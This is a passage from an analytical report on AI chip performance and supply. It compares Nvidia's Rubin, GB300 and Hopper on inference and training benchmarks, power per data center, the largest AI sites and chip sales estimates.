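| Low speeds | About 2× | Under 3× |
| 150 | Between 2× and 4× | About 10× |
| 200 | About 4× | About 6× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

Ibarra and colleagues don't treat the ratio of 5.4 at 300 tokens per second as a sign that Rubin's lead grows, because that is the fastest the GB300 can run, which inflates the ratio. Rubin also costs more to own and run, an estimated $3.57 per GPU-hour against $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. Against July 2026 software, Rubin's tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and 3 times cheaper at 200.

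Some of CoreWeave's test choices probably limited Rubin's results. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is much smaller than the multi-trillion-parameter models that Rubin's memory suits best. The test also used single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, whereas coding agents work through tens or hundreds of turns and include the whole history in each new prompt.

SemiAnalysis released AgentX in August 2026 to measure inference for coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on each system with the original timing (*AgentX*, 2026). In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

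Most of that input repeats earlier turns, so a system can store the results of processing it in a KV cache and read them back instead of recomputing them. This makes memory size very important. An eight-GPU server with B300 chips had the stored results for 91% of the repeated text in its high-bandwidth memory while handling 384 sessions. A B200 server with two-thirds as much memory had them for 73% while handling about half as many sessions, and it had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

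Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold lead for Rubin over the GB300 comes from its own run of AgentX, and in August it said the result was awaiting review by SemiAnalysis. Ibarra and colleagues calculated a roughly 4-fold lead at similar speeds on DeepSeek-R1. The larger model and longer prompts in Nvidia's test probably explain part of the difference, since both use more memory. The GB300 may also have been close to its speed limit at 160 tokens per second. Nvidia expects further software gains on both chips.

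Nvidia's figures for Blackwell's gains over Hopper also vary widely. Nvidia cites InferenceX data for the 50-fold gain, which applies to DeepSeek-R1. In Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, the GB300's best lead over Hopper is 25 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 times on GLM5.1 and 10 times on Kimi K2.6. On AgentX, the lead is 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times on Kimi K3.

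The jump to 80 is partly because Kimi K3 is too large for one standard Hopper server. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. Eight H200 GPUs, the most that NVLink joins in a standard Hopper server, hold about 1,130 gigabytes, so the model has to span two servers and send data over the slower network between them. A single NVLink group of 72 GB300 GPUs has more than 20,000 gigabytes. Software also contributes. Quilici and colleagues note that engineers have put little work into running Kimi K3 on Hopper.

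Software for new chips also changes quickly. Nvidia reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in a month, so a comparison between two chips can be out of date within weeks if only one chip's software is updated.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a similar benchmark, AA-AgentPerf. It counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting targets for response speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of about 24. The ratio per GPU is higher, at 41, because each GB300 uses more power than an H200.

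### MLPerf's inference tests

MLPerf's inference results are closer to the ratings. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf Inference (6.1), Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput, according to Nvidia. This is the best of several results, and it exceeds Rubin's advantage in rated 4-bit speed (2.3 times) and memory bandwidth (2.4 times). It works out to about 2.3 times the GB300's throughput per watt of maximum chip power, close to what Ibarra and colleagues found at low speeds. Nvidia says software alone made its systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round.

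MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark, sends requests to a running service and raises the number of simultaneous users step by step. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) shows why results across the full range of loads matter. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, each user got 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total.

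Nvidia reports more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, when every user must get at least 50 tokens per second. NVIDIA (2026) gives the raw numbers in a footnote:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power, kilowatts | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
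| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

Rubin's result is 11 times the GB300's per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. The GB300 system served only one request per GPU, so it got almost no benefit from batching, and a better-tuned system might have done much better. The two entries may also count power differently. The GB300 entry lists 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, below the chip's maximum of 1.4, while Rubin's lists 3.15, well above its maximum of 2.3. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's was still provisional when Nvidia published the comparison.

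### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Benchmarks cover only a few systems and models, so they can't show how fast the world's inference capacity is growing. Epoch AI's index, which Jason Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), estimates that growth by modeling how each chip would perform on a fixed set of agentic tasks. It counts memory and links as well as FLOP/s. Its unit is the GB300, so a chip with half the GB300's modeled output counts as half a GB300.

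Nexithon Technologies reports that by this measure a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The index also accounts for the benefit of a large NVLink group, so a GPU in a GB300 NVL72 rack counts for about 1.9 times as much as one in an eight-GPU B300 server, even though both use the same silicon.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to get the figure in its title. Over the same year, 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it provided about 1.8 times as much agentic inference at the end as at the start. The gain came from buyers moving to chips with more memory and larger NVLink groups.

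Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from May 2026, was lower. It modeled inference capacity as growing 3.4 times a year, the same rate Epoch then gave for compute. That model assumed that either arithmetic or memory bandwidth limited each stage, and it did not model traffic between GPUs separately, so it captured little of the benefit of large NVLink groups. The new index probably better reflects how agents use these racks, but it is also a model, and its result depends on the tasks assumed. For short prompts and slow responses, the gap between inference capacity and 8-bit compute would be smaller.

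### How much carries over to reinforcement learning

These gains matter for training because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate attempts. Generation's share of a run depends on the method. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if a developer generates each attempt once and trains on it once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

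Generation usually takes a larger share of the GPU time, because memory bandwidth keeps a generating GPU far below its rated speed. If utilization during generation were a fifth of that during training, generation would take about 63% of the GPU time. If the developer also discarded half the attempts before training, it would take about 77%. Long prompts and repeated passes over the same attempts would change these hypothetical shares.

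The overall gain from a new chip then follows from the share of time, *g*, that the old chip spends generating:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*g* ÷ generation speedup + (1 − *g*) ÷ training speedup)

The table below uses Rubin's 1.94-fold gain over the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 as the training speedup. For generation, it uses the 3.7-fold speedup from MLPerf Inference and, as an extreme case, a 30-fold speedup.

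| Share of time spent generating | Generation 3.7× as fast | Generation 30× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| 75% | 3.0× | 6.5× |

Even a 30-fold gain in generation speed would make a run only 3.6 times as fast if half the time went to training. A gain that large is unlikely anyway. No user is waiting for the model's attempts, so the developer can run large batches at low speed per attempt, where Rubin's lead over the GB300 is smallest. Quilici and colleagues likewise describe the high-throughput, slow-response end of the curve as useful for batch jobs and very long-running agents.

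Long agentic attempts are a partial exception. An attempt at a coding task may take hundreds of turns, and each turn can't start until the previous one finishes, so slow generation can delay the next update to the model. These attempts also build up long histories, which favor chips with more memory. But a faster GPU does not shorten the part of the time that the agent spends running tests and other tools on ordinary processors.

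In MLPerf's reinforcement learning test, Rubin has so far been only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300, a much smaller gain than in inference. If the GB300 had spent 50 of every 100 seconds on generation, and Rubin had done that part 3.7 times as fast, generation would have taken Rubin about 14 seconds. Rubin took about 71 seconds in total, so the rest of the work would have taken it about 57 seconds, compared with 50 on the GB300. Either generation took much less than half the time in that test, or it sped up by much less than 3.7 times.

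## How much computing a data center gets from each megawatt

Electricity often limits an AI data center more than the supply of chips does. A utility approves a fixed number of megawatts for a site, or the company builds a power plant of a fixed size. The number of GPUs that can run there is that power divided by what one GPU needs, including its share of networking and cooling. At a site already using all its power, switching to chips that are twice as fast but use twice as much power adds no computing capacity, because only half as many can run.

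*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projected that if the growth of the previous six years continued, the leading system in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. The researchers thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. They expected power to be the main constraint, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Even if they are right about the country as a whole, substations and cooling equipment still limit how much power a finished site can use.

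### From the grid to the GPU

Epoch AI estimated where the power goes at peak load in a data center full of GB200 racks. Of every 100 watts that enter the site:

- About 29 go to cooling, lighting and losses in converting the current. The other 71 are called IT power.
- About 9 go to the switches between racks and to the computers that manage the cluster.
- About 22 go to the processors, NVLink switches and other parts that share a rack with the GPUs.
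- About 41 reach the GPUs.

Working outward from the chip gives the same result as a formula:

site power = GPU power × 1.53 (rest of the rack) × 1.14 (rest of the IT equipment) × 1.4 (rest of the site)

The factors multiply to 2.44, so a GB200 GPU with a 1,200-watt maximum needs about 2.9 kilowatts at the site.

The 1.4 is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is its total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, both at peak load. Annual averages are lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. At a PUE of 1.2, the multiplier falls from 2.44 to 2.1. Epoch AI multiplied the combined power rating of all AI chips sold through 2025 by 2.5 to estimate that they would need about 30 gigawatts.

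NVIDIA divides up a 100-megawatt site differently, assigning 20 megawatts to the facility, 10 to losses in the racks, and 10 to the time the cluster loses to failures, restarts and saving checkpoints. That leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. Epoch AI's formula, which describes a site at full load, does not include the deduction for lost time.

### Rack power and measured draw

Nvidia rates its eight-GPU Hopper server, the DGX H100, at 10.2 kilowatts, so 72 H100s need nine servers and 92 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) puts Blackwell racks at up to about 120 kilowatts. For a GB200 rack, Nvidia starts from 125 kilowatts in its own tests, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 implies 132. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at the Max-P setting, 20% more than at Max-Q, so the rack should need about 189 kilowatts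 at Max-Q.

| System | Rated power, kilowatts | Kilowatts per GPU | Multiple of GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server, 8 GPUs | 10.2 | 1.28 | 1.82 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Max-Q | About 189 | 2.63 | 1.46 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Max-P | 227 | 3.15 | 1.37 |

The last column falls with each generation, so a larger share of a rack's power now reaches the GPUs. Part of the drop from 1.82 to 1.53 may come from which cooling equipment the power figures include. An H100 server's power includes its cooling fans, while a liquid-cooled rack relies more on pumps and coolers elsewhere in the building.

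Nvidia's MLPerf Endpoints entry for Rubin lists 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, evidently because it counts each GPU's share of the whole rack's 227-kilowatt rating. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra would use up to 600 kilowatts.

These figures are all power ratings, and systems draw less in use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with power data that a cloud company had submitted to MLPerf Training. Even the most demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating, or about 7.8 kilowatts. Estimates that assumed the full rating were off by 27% to 37%.

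A company that planned for 76% of the rating could fit about 1.3 times as many H100 servers on the same supply. The risk is in the power peaks, because a site's wiring has to withstand the swings within a training step. The Brookhaven instruments recorded power every five minutes, too slowly to catch those swings.

### Nvidia's 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts

NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. This allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for everything in the data center, only 0.2 kilowatts more than the GPU itself can draw at its maximum setting, Max-P. If all 40,000 ran at Max-P, the racks would need 126 megawatts, not counting cooling or the network between racks.

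Nvidia's figure assumes MaxLPS, which stands for Maximum Land Power Shell. Max-P and Max-Q are power limits on the chip. MaxLPS is a way of designing and running a whole site so that it can hold more GPUs than it could power if every rack drew its maximum at the same moment. It has three parts:

- Software compares each rack's power limit with what the rack is using and lends the difference to others. It repeats this every few seconds by sending new limits to the management chip in each server. Hardware has to handle faster spikes.
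- Preset profiles adjust a GPU's power for the kind of work it is doing, so a job that is waiting for memory doesn't spend power on a high clock speed.
- The racks accept cooling water at 45°C. In many climates outside air can cool water that warm without chillers, which frees power for computing.

In one of Nvidia's examples, racks with fixed limits leave 170 of 540 kilowatts unused, and sharing that power makes room for another rack. In Nvidia's inference tests, MaxLPS reduced the power that had to be set aside for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.5 from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and for a Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 from 136 to 101 kilowatts, with no loss of throughput. The original 136 kilowatts was already 40% below the Rubin rack's Max-P rating, so the test was a light load for that rack.

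The figure of 40,000 appears to be Max-P capacity plus 40%, the most Nvidia says MaxLPS can add. At a PUE of 1.1, a 227-kilowatt rack needs about 250 kilowatts from the grid, so one megawatt can power four racks, or 288 GPUs. Adding 40% brings that to about 400. Nvidia calls the 400 an illustrative inference scenario at that PUE and says testing on Rubin is still in progress.

The table below shows how many Rubin GPUs 100 megawatts can support at different levels of rack power. It includes Epoch AI's 14% allowance for equipment outside the racks, a figure that comes from a GB200 design and may be different for Rubin.

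| Rack power | Kilowatts | GPUs at a PUE of 1.1 | GPUs at a PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-P | 227 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Max-Q | 189 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| 76% of Max-P, as in the H100 measurements | 173 | 33,000 | 26,000 |
| What 40,000 GPUs require | 144 | 40,000 | 31,000 |
| Nvidia's inference test with MaxLPS | 101 | 57,000 | 45,000 |

Nvidia's claim is therefore believable for a site that mostly runs inference and has very efficient cooling. A site that mostly trains models would hold perhaps 25,000 to 33,000 GPUs with the same cooling, and fewer with ordinary cooling. Nvidia acknowledges that a site with a lot of training may have to start with fewer racks and add more as its work shifts to inference. Sharing power works best when some racks are busy while others are not, and the GPUs in a large training run tend to be busy at the same time.

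Nvidia also credits the site with 700 exaFLOP/s of dense FP8 speed, which is 40,000 GPUs times the full rating of 17.5 petaFLOP/s each. That combines the number of GPUs that fit at reduced power with the speed of a GPU at full power. A training run limited by arithmetic can't have both. A run whose GPUs spend most of their time waiting for memory and links could come closer, but it would not be using the 700 exaFLOP/s.

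### H100-equivalents per gigawatt

The same method gives the rated computing capacity per gigawatt for each generation. The GB300 column assumes that the rest of the rack draws as much power as it does in a GB200 rack.

| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin, Max-P | Rubin, Max-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power per GPU, kilowatts | 1.45 | 2.09 | 2.32 | 3.59 | 3.00 |
| H100-equivalents per GPU | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 7.4–8.8 |
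| Millions of H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 2.46 | 2.46–2.95 |
| Millions per gigawatt of site power, at a PUE of 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.76 | 1.76–2.11 |

The Max-Q range reflects uncertainty about how much speed the chip loses at 1,800 watts. Nvidia's figure of 700 exaFLOP/s in 100 megawatts would be 3.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of site power, twice the Max-P figure in the last row. With a PUE of 1.1, as in Nvidia's scenario, Rubin would reach 2.2 to 2.7 million.

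Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses, is a good check on the Blackwell columns because the companies have disclosed a lot about it. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site has eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. All eight buildings together have 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, or 1.24 million per gigawatt of IT power, which is close to the table's 1.21 million for the GB200.

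Total site power also gives a similar result. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of one Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. At 147 megawatts per building, the site has 0.87 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of grid power. But Epoch AI assigns all eight buildings the same computing capacity, even though it thinks the site has both B200 and B300 chips. If the later buildings hold mostly B300s, which draw more power for the same 8-bit speed, the site's true capacity is probably somewhat lower.

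There is no comparable Rubin site yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that another Stargate site, under construction 20 kilometers away, will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 megawatts, or 2.6 million per gigawatt. This is within the Rubin range in the table, but it isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI based the projection on the efficiency of the chips it expects to be available.

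Rated 8-bit speed per megawatt of IT power rose 1.75-fold from the H100 to the GB200. Speed per watt of chip power rose less, by 1.47-fold, because the rest of the server used a smaller share of the power in the GB200. Rubin at Max-P doubles the GB200's 8-bit speed per megawatt. In BF16, Rubin at Max-P is about 7% slower per megawatt than the GB200, and Rubin at Max-Q is between 7% slower and 12% faster.

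The gain in measured training speed is much smaller than the gain in 8-bit ratings. Going by the MLPerf results, Rubin at Max-P does about 1.25 times as much training per megawatt of IT power as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, and the same or slightly less on the other tests. The gains per watt of chip power were nearly the same.

Power is also a fair guide to cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. It uses the same figure for every generation because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. The estimates by Ibarra and colleagues fit this pattern, since an hour on a Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much as an hour on a GB300. Computing per dollar therefore rises roughly in proportion to computing per megawatt.

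### The largest data centers

Few companies publish the power capacity or chip counts of their sites, so Epoch AI estimates most of them. It counts the cooling units in satellite images, works out how much heat they can remove and converts that to IT power. It then checks the result against building permits, backup generators and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger. When Epoch AI misidentified the type of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the size of the building.

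By late November 2026 Epoch AI had five sites above 600 megawatts of IT power:

| Site | Main supplier of chips | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Meta | Nvidia | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
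| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | Nvidia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has more power than Abilene but about 20% less 8-bit computing capacity, because it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. The estimates also change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, less than New Carlisle.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. In September, Epoch AI found that the highest IT power of any data center had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, from 237 megawatts at Papillion to 946 at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

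Computing capacity at the record sites grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing capacity came from using more power and 30% from more computing per watt.

The 1.4 is a loose estimate. The computing trend rests on ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Even if the power trend were exact, computing per watt could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 1 (no gain) to 2.2 a year. Epoch AI also derives most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners were buying at the time, so the ratio of the two trends partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about chips.

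The record-holders also use different kinds of chips. Google builds its sites around its own TPUs and Amazon around Trainium, so the record can pass from one chip family to another without any chip getting better. Papillion had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt in August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which opened a month later with 100,000 H100s on 139 megawatts, had 720. Compute per megawatt grew about 70% a year from Papillion to Colossus 2, but only about 25% a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2. The second comparison better reflects progress in Nvidia's chips, though it ends just before Rubin racks begin to arrive in large numbers.

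In June, Epoch AI predicted that no site would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the record for a single site to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents on about 1,700 megawatts. Hyperion would then use 1.3 times as much power as Colossus 2 does today and get nearly 1.9 times as much computing from each megawatt, so newer chips would account for most of the increase in computing capacity.

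The power of the largest data center would fall behind its trend of doubling every ten months. The largest planned site, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2,260 megawatts in May 2028, whereas continuing the trend from June 2026 would give more than 4,500.

The largest data center may not be the largest training cluster, because a company can divide one site among many jobs and customers. It can also link several sites for one training run, though this is still uncommon. Idle time and maintenance typically reduce average power use to 60% to 80% of capacity.

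### The yearly trend in energy efficiency

The record sites' gain of 1.4 times a year matches an older estimate for individual chips. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI still cites the 40% rate.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates use different number formats. Rahman measured 16-bit speed per watt, and his data ended before Blackwell. Nvidia's chips have since fallen far behind the trend in that format. The H100 reached 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt, and four more years of 40% annual growth would have raised that to 5.4, but Rubin reaches 1.7 at its maximum setting.

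The records use 8-bit speed, which has improved much faster than 16-bit speed. Counting savings in the rest of the rack, the computing a whole site gets from each megawatt grows 38% to 44% a year from the H100 to Rubin in FP8, and 13% to 18% a year in BF16. The 40% trend therefore still holds for a lab that trains in FP8.

Pilz and colleagues measured the trend over a longer period, using a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Among systems that ranked in the world's ten fastest when they opened, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power doubled every year, while speed per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because the chips became more efficient.

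Buyers of the largest systems moved to the newest chips first, so they did better than the chip industry as a whole, whose 16-bit speed per chip rose by a factor of about 1.38 a year. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, includes few of Google's TPUs, and ends while the H100 was still the dominant chip. A similar study of the years since would probably find a slower gain per watt in 16-bit arithmetic and a faster one in 8-bit.

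## Sales figures and the time it takes to install a new generation

A faster chip adds to the world's training capacity only after customers buy and install it in large numbers. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so researchers estimate the number from the revenue.

### From revenue to chip counts

Epoch AI starts with the part of Nvidia's data center revenue that the company calls compute, which covers GPUs and servers but not networking equipment. It removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud rentals, splits the rest among chip models according to what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's part by an estimated average price:

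chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 per GPU, the price Epoch AI uses for the GB200, that comes to about 300,000 GPUs.

The average price is the least reliable input, because large buyers negotiate in private. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, and some include the server. Analysts' figures for a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but that includes networking, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU.

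In late 2025, Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell dies through October, excluding China. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, so that is 3 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The Blackwell gap is too large to come from rounding, since 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5 million dies. The model may assign too much of 2025's revenue to Hopper, or its Blackwell prices may be too high.

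The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its H100 prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's total. The estimate therefore depends in part on the figure used to check it. A coding error had also lowered the count for a while by using higher prices than intended, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures, and its ranges for single quarters of Nvidia sales are much narrower, at roughly 15% to 18% either way. Huang's Blackwell total is 18% above the model's, about the edge of that range. A mistaken price would shift every quarter in the same direction, so adding up quarters doesn't make the total more certain.

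### Chips and computing capacity by generation

Adding up the quarterly estimates from Epoch AI gives Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022 through October 2025, this time with China included:

| Chips | Number sold | Share of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 (before Hopper) | 1.0 million | 11% | 0.3 million | 3% |
| H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 4.4 million | 47% | 4.4 million | 39% |
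| H20 (Hopper) | 1.5 million | 16% | 0.2 million | 2% |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 million | 27% | 6.4 million | 56% |
| Total | 9.5 million | | 11.4 million | |

After roughly a year on sale, Blackwell made up about a quarter of the chips and more than half of the compute. Using Huang's figure of 3 million GPUs instead of the model's 2.54 million would put its share of the compute at 60%. The H20 made up a larger share of the chips than of the compute, because each one counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia slowed it down to comply with US limits on exports to China.

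In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that all chipmakers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia's sales only through October. The total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Li found that compute grew 2.6-fold in the following year, which would put the total at around 40 million by the autumn of 2026, though this is extrapolated from rounded figures.

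### Blackwell's slow start

Nvidia launched Hopper in March 2022 and was shipping it by October. Blackwell, launched in March 2024, took a little longer because of a design flaw. The chips worked, but the flaw left too few usable chips on each wafer. Nvidia said in August 2024 that it had changed the mask used to print the chip, and in October Huang said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. Volume shipments began in late 2024.

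The NVL72 rack needs liquid cooling, which most customers had not used for Hopper. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson describes widespread rumors that overheating and leaks delayed installation, but doesn't say by how long.

Blackwell's problems don't show up clearly in Nvidia's sales. The chips brought in about a third of data center revenue in their first quarter of volume shipments and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next. Nvidia can record revenue when a server maker takes the chips, which may be well before a data center has a working rack, so the problems probably delayed the use of Blackwell more than its sales.

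Blackwell Ultra was rolled out even faster. It made up about half of Blackwell sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025 and two-thirds in the next. Its racks were similar to those customers already had, and Nvidia and its suppliers had by then fixed many of the early faults.

### Rubin's first months

In April 2026, Rubin looked likely to be late. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) raised Blackwell's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments for the year from 61% to 71% and lowered that of Hopper and Rubin combined. Nvidia started making Rubin components that spring, and the first revenue-generating racks shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

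Kress forecast that Rubin would supply about 20% of data center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25. Shilov (2026) reported Rubin sales of $20 billion in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and NVIDIA reported total data center revenue of $107.6 billion, so Rubin's share was 19%. By mid-November, Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to 钛媒体's Chinese news item *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

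Nvidia calls this the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, since Blackwell's first volume quarter brought in $11 billion. Rubin started at a smaller share of data center revenue, 19% compared with a third for Blackwell, because Nvidia's sales had tripled in the meantime.

The best figure for Rubin's volume comes from Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for large-scale computing, who said on December 1, 2026 that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a Korean report on the speech, 박 (2026) calculates that this is 72,000 GPUs a month and adds that only one month passed between the first production rack and deliveries to customers.

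Each Rubin GPU has 8.8 times the H100's dense 8-bit speed, so 72,000 of them a month add about 630,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares this with monthly averages for the older generations, based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Chips | Period | GPUs a month | H100-equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Third quarter of 2024, their peak | 264,000 | 264,000 |
| Blackwell | Third quarter of 2025 | 296,000 | 748,000 |
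| Rubin | December 2026 | 72,000 or more | 630,000 or more |

Rubin is shipping a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell did a year earlier, but it already adds 84% as much 8-bit compute. The result depends heavily on the number format. In BF16, a Rubin GPU is only 4 times as fast as an H100, so a month's shipments match 290,000 H100s. Based on the rough MLPerf gains of 6.5 to 8 times, they match 470,000 to 580,000.

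Google's TPUs are also a source of new compute. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At 1,000 racks a month, Rubin would add 1.9 million H100-equivalents in three months.

Buck's rate only roughly fits the $20 billion. Analysts put a GB300 rack at $3 million to $4 million, and Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300. If rack prices follow the same ratio, a Rubin rack costs $4.5 million to $6 million, and $20 billion would buy 3,300 to 4,400 of them. At 1,000 a month from the start of August, fewer than 3,000 would have shipped by October 25. Either the racks cost more than this, or part of the revenue was for networking and for parts that server makers had not yet built into racks.

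Rubin Ultra may take longer to reach volume because its Kyber rack has reportedly slipped to 2028, which Nvidia denies. Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin in July 2026 and the company called its roadmap "intact", but Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang did not address the Kyber rumor. If the report is right, Nvidia's capacity growth through 2027 will depend mostly on how many racks of the current size it can ship.

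### From delivery to a trained model

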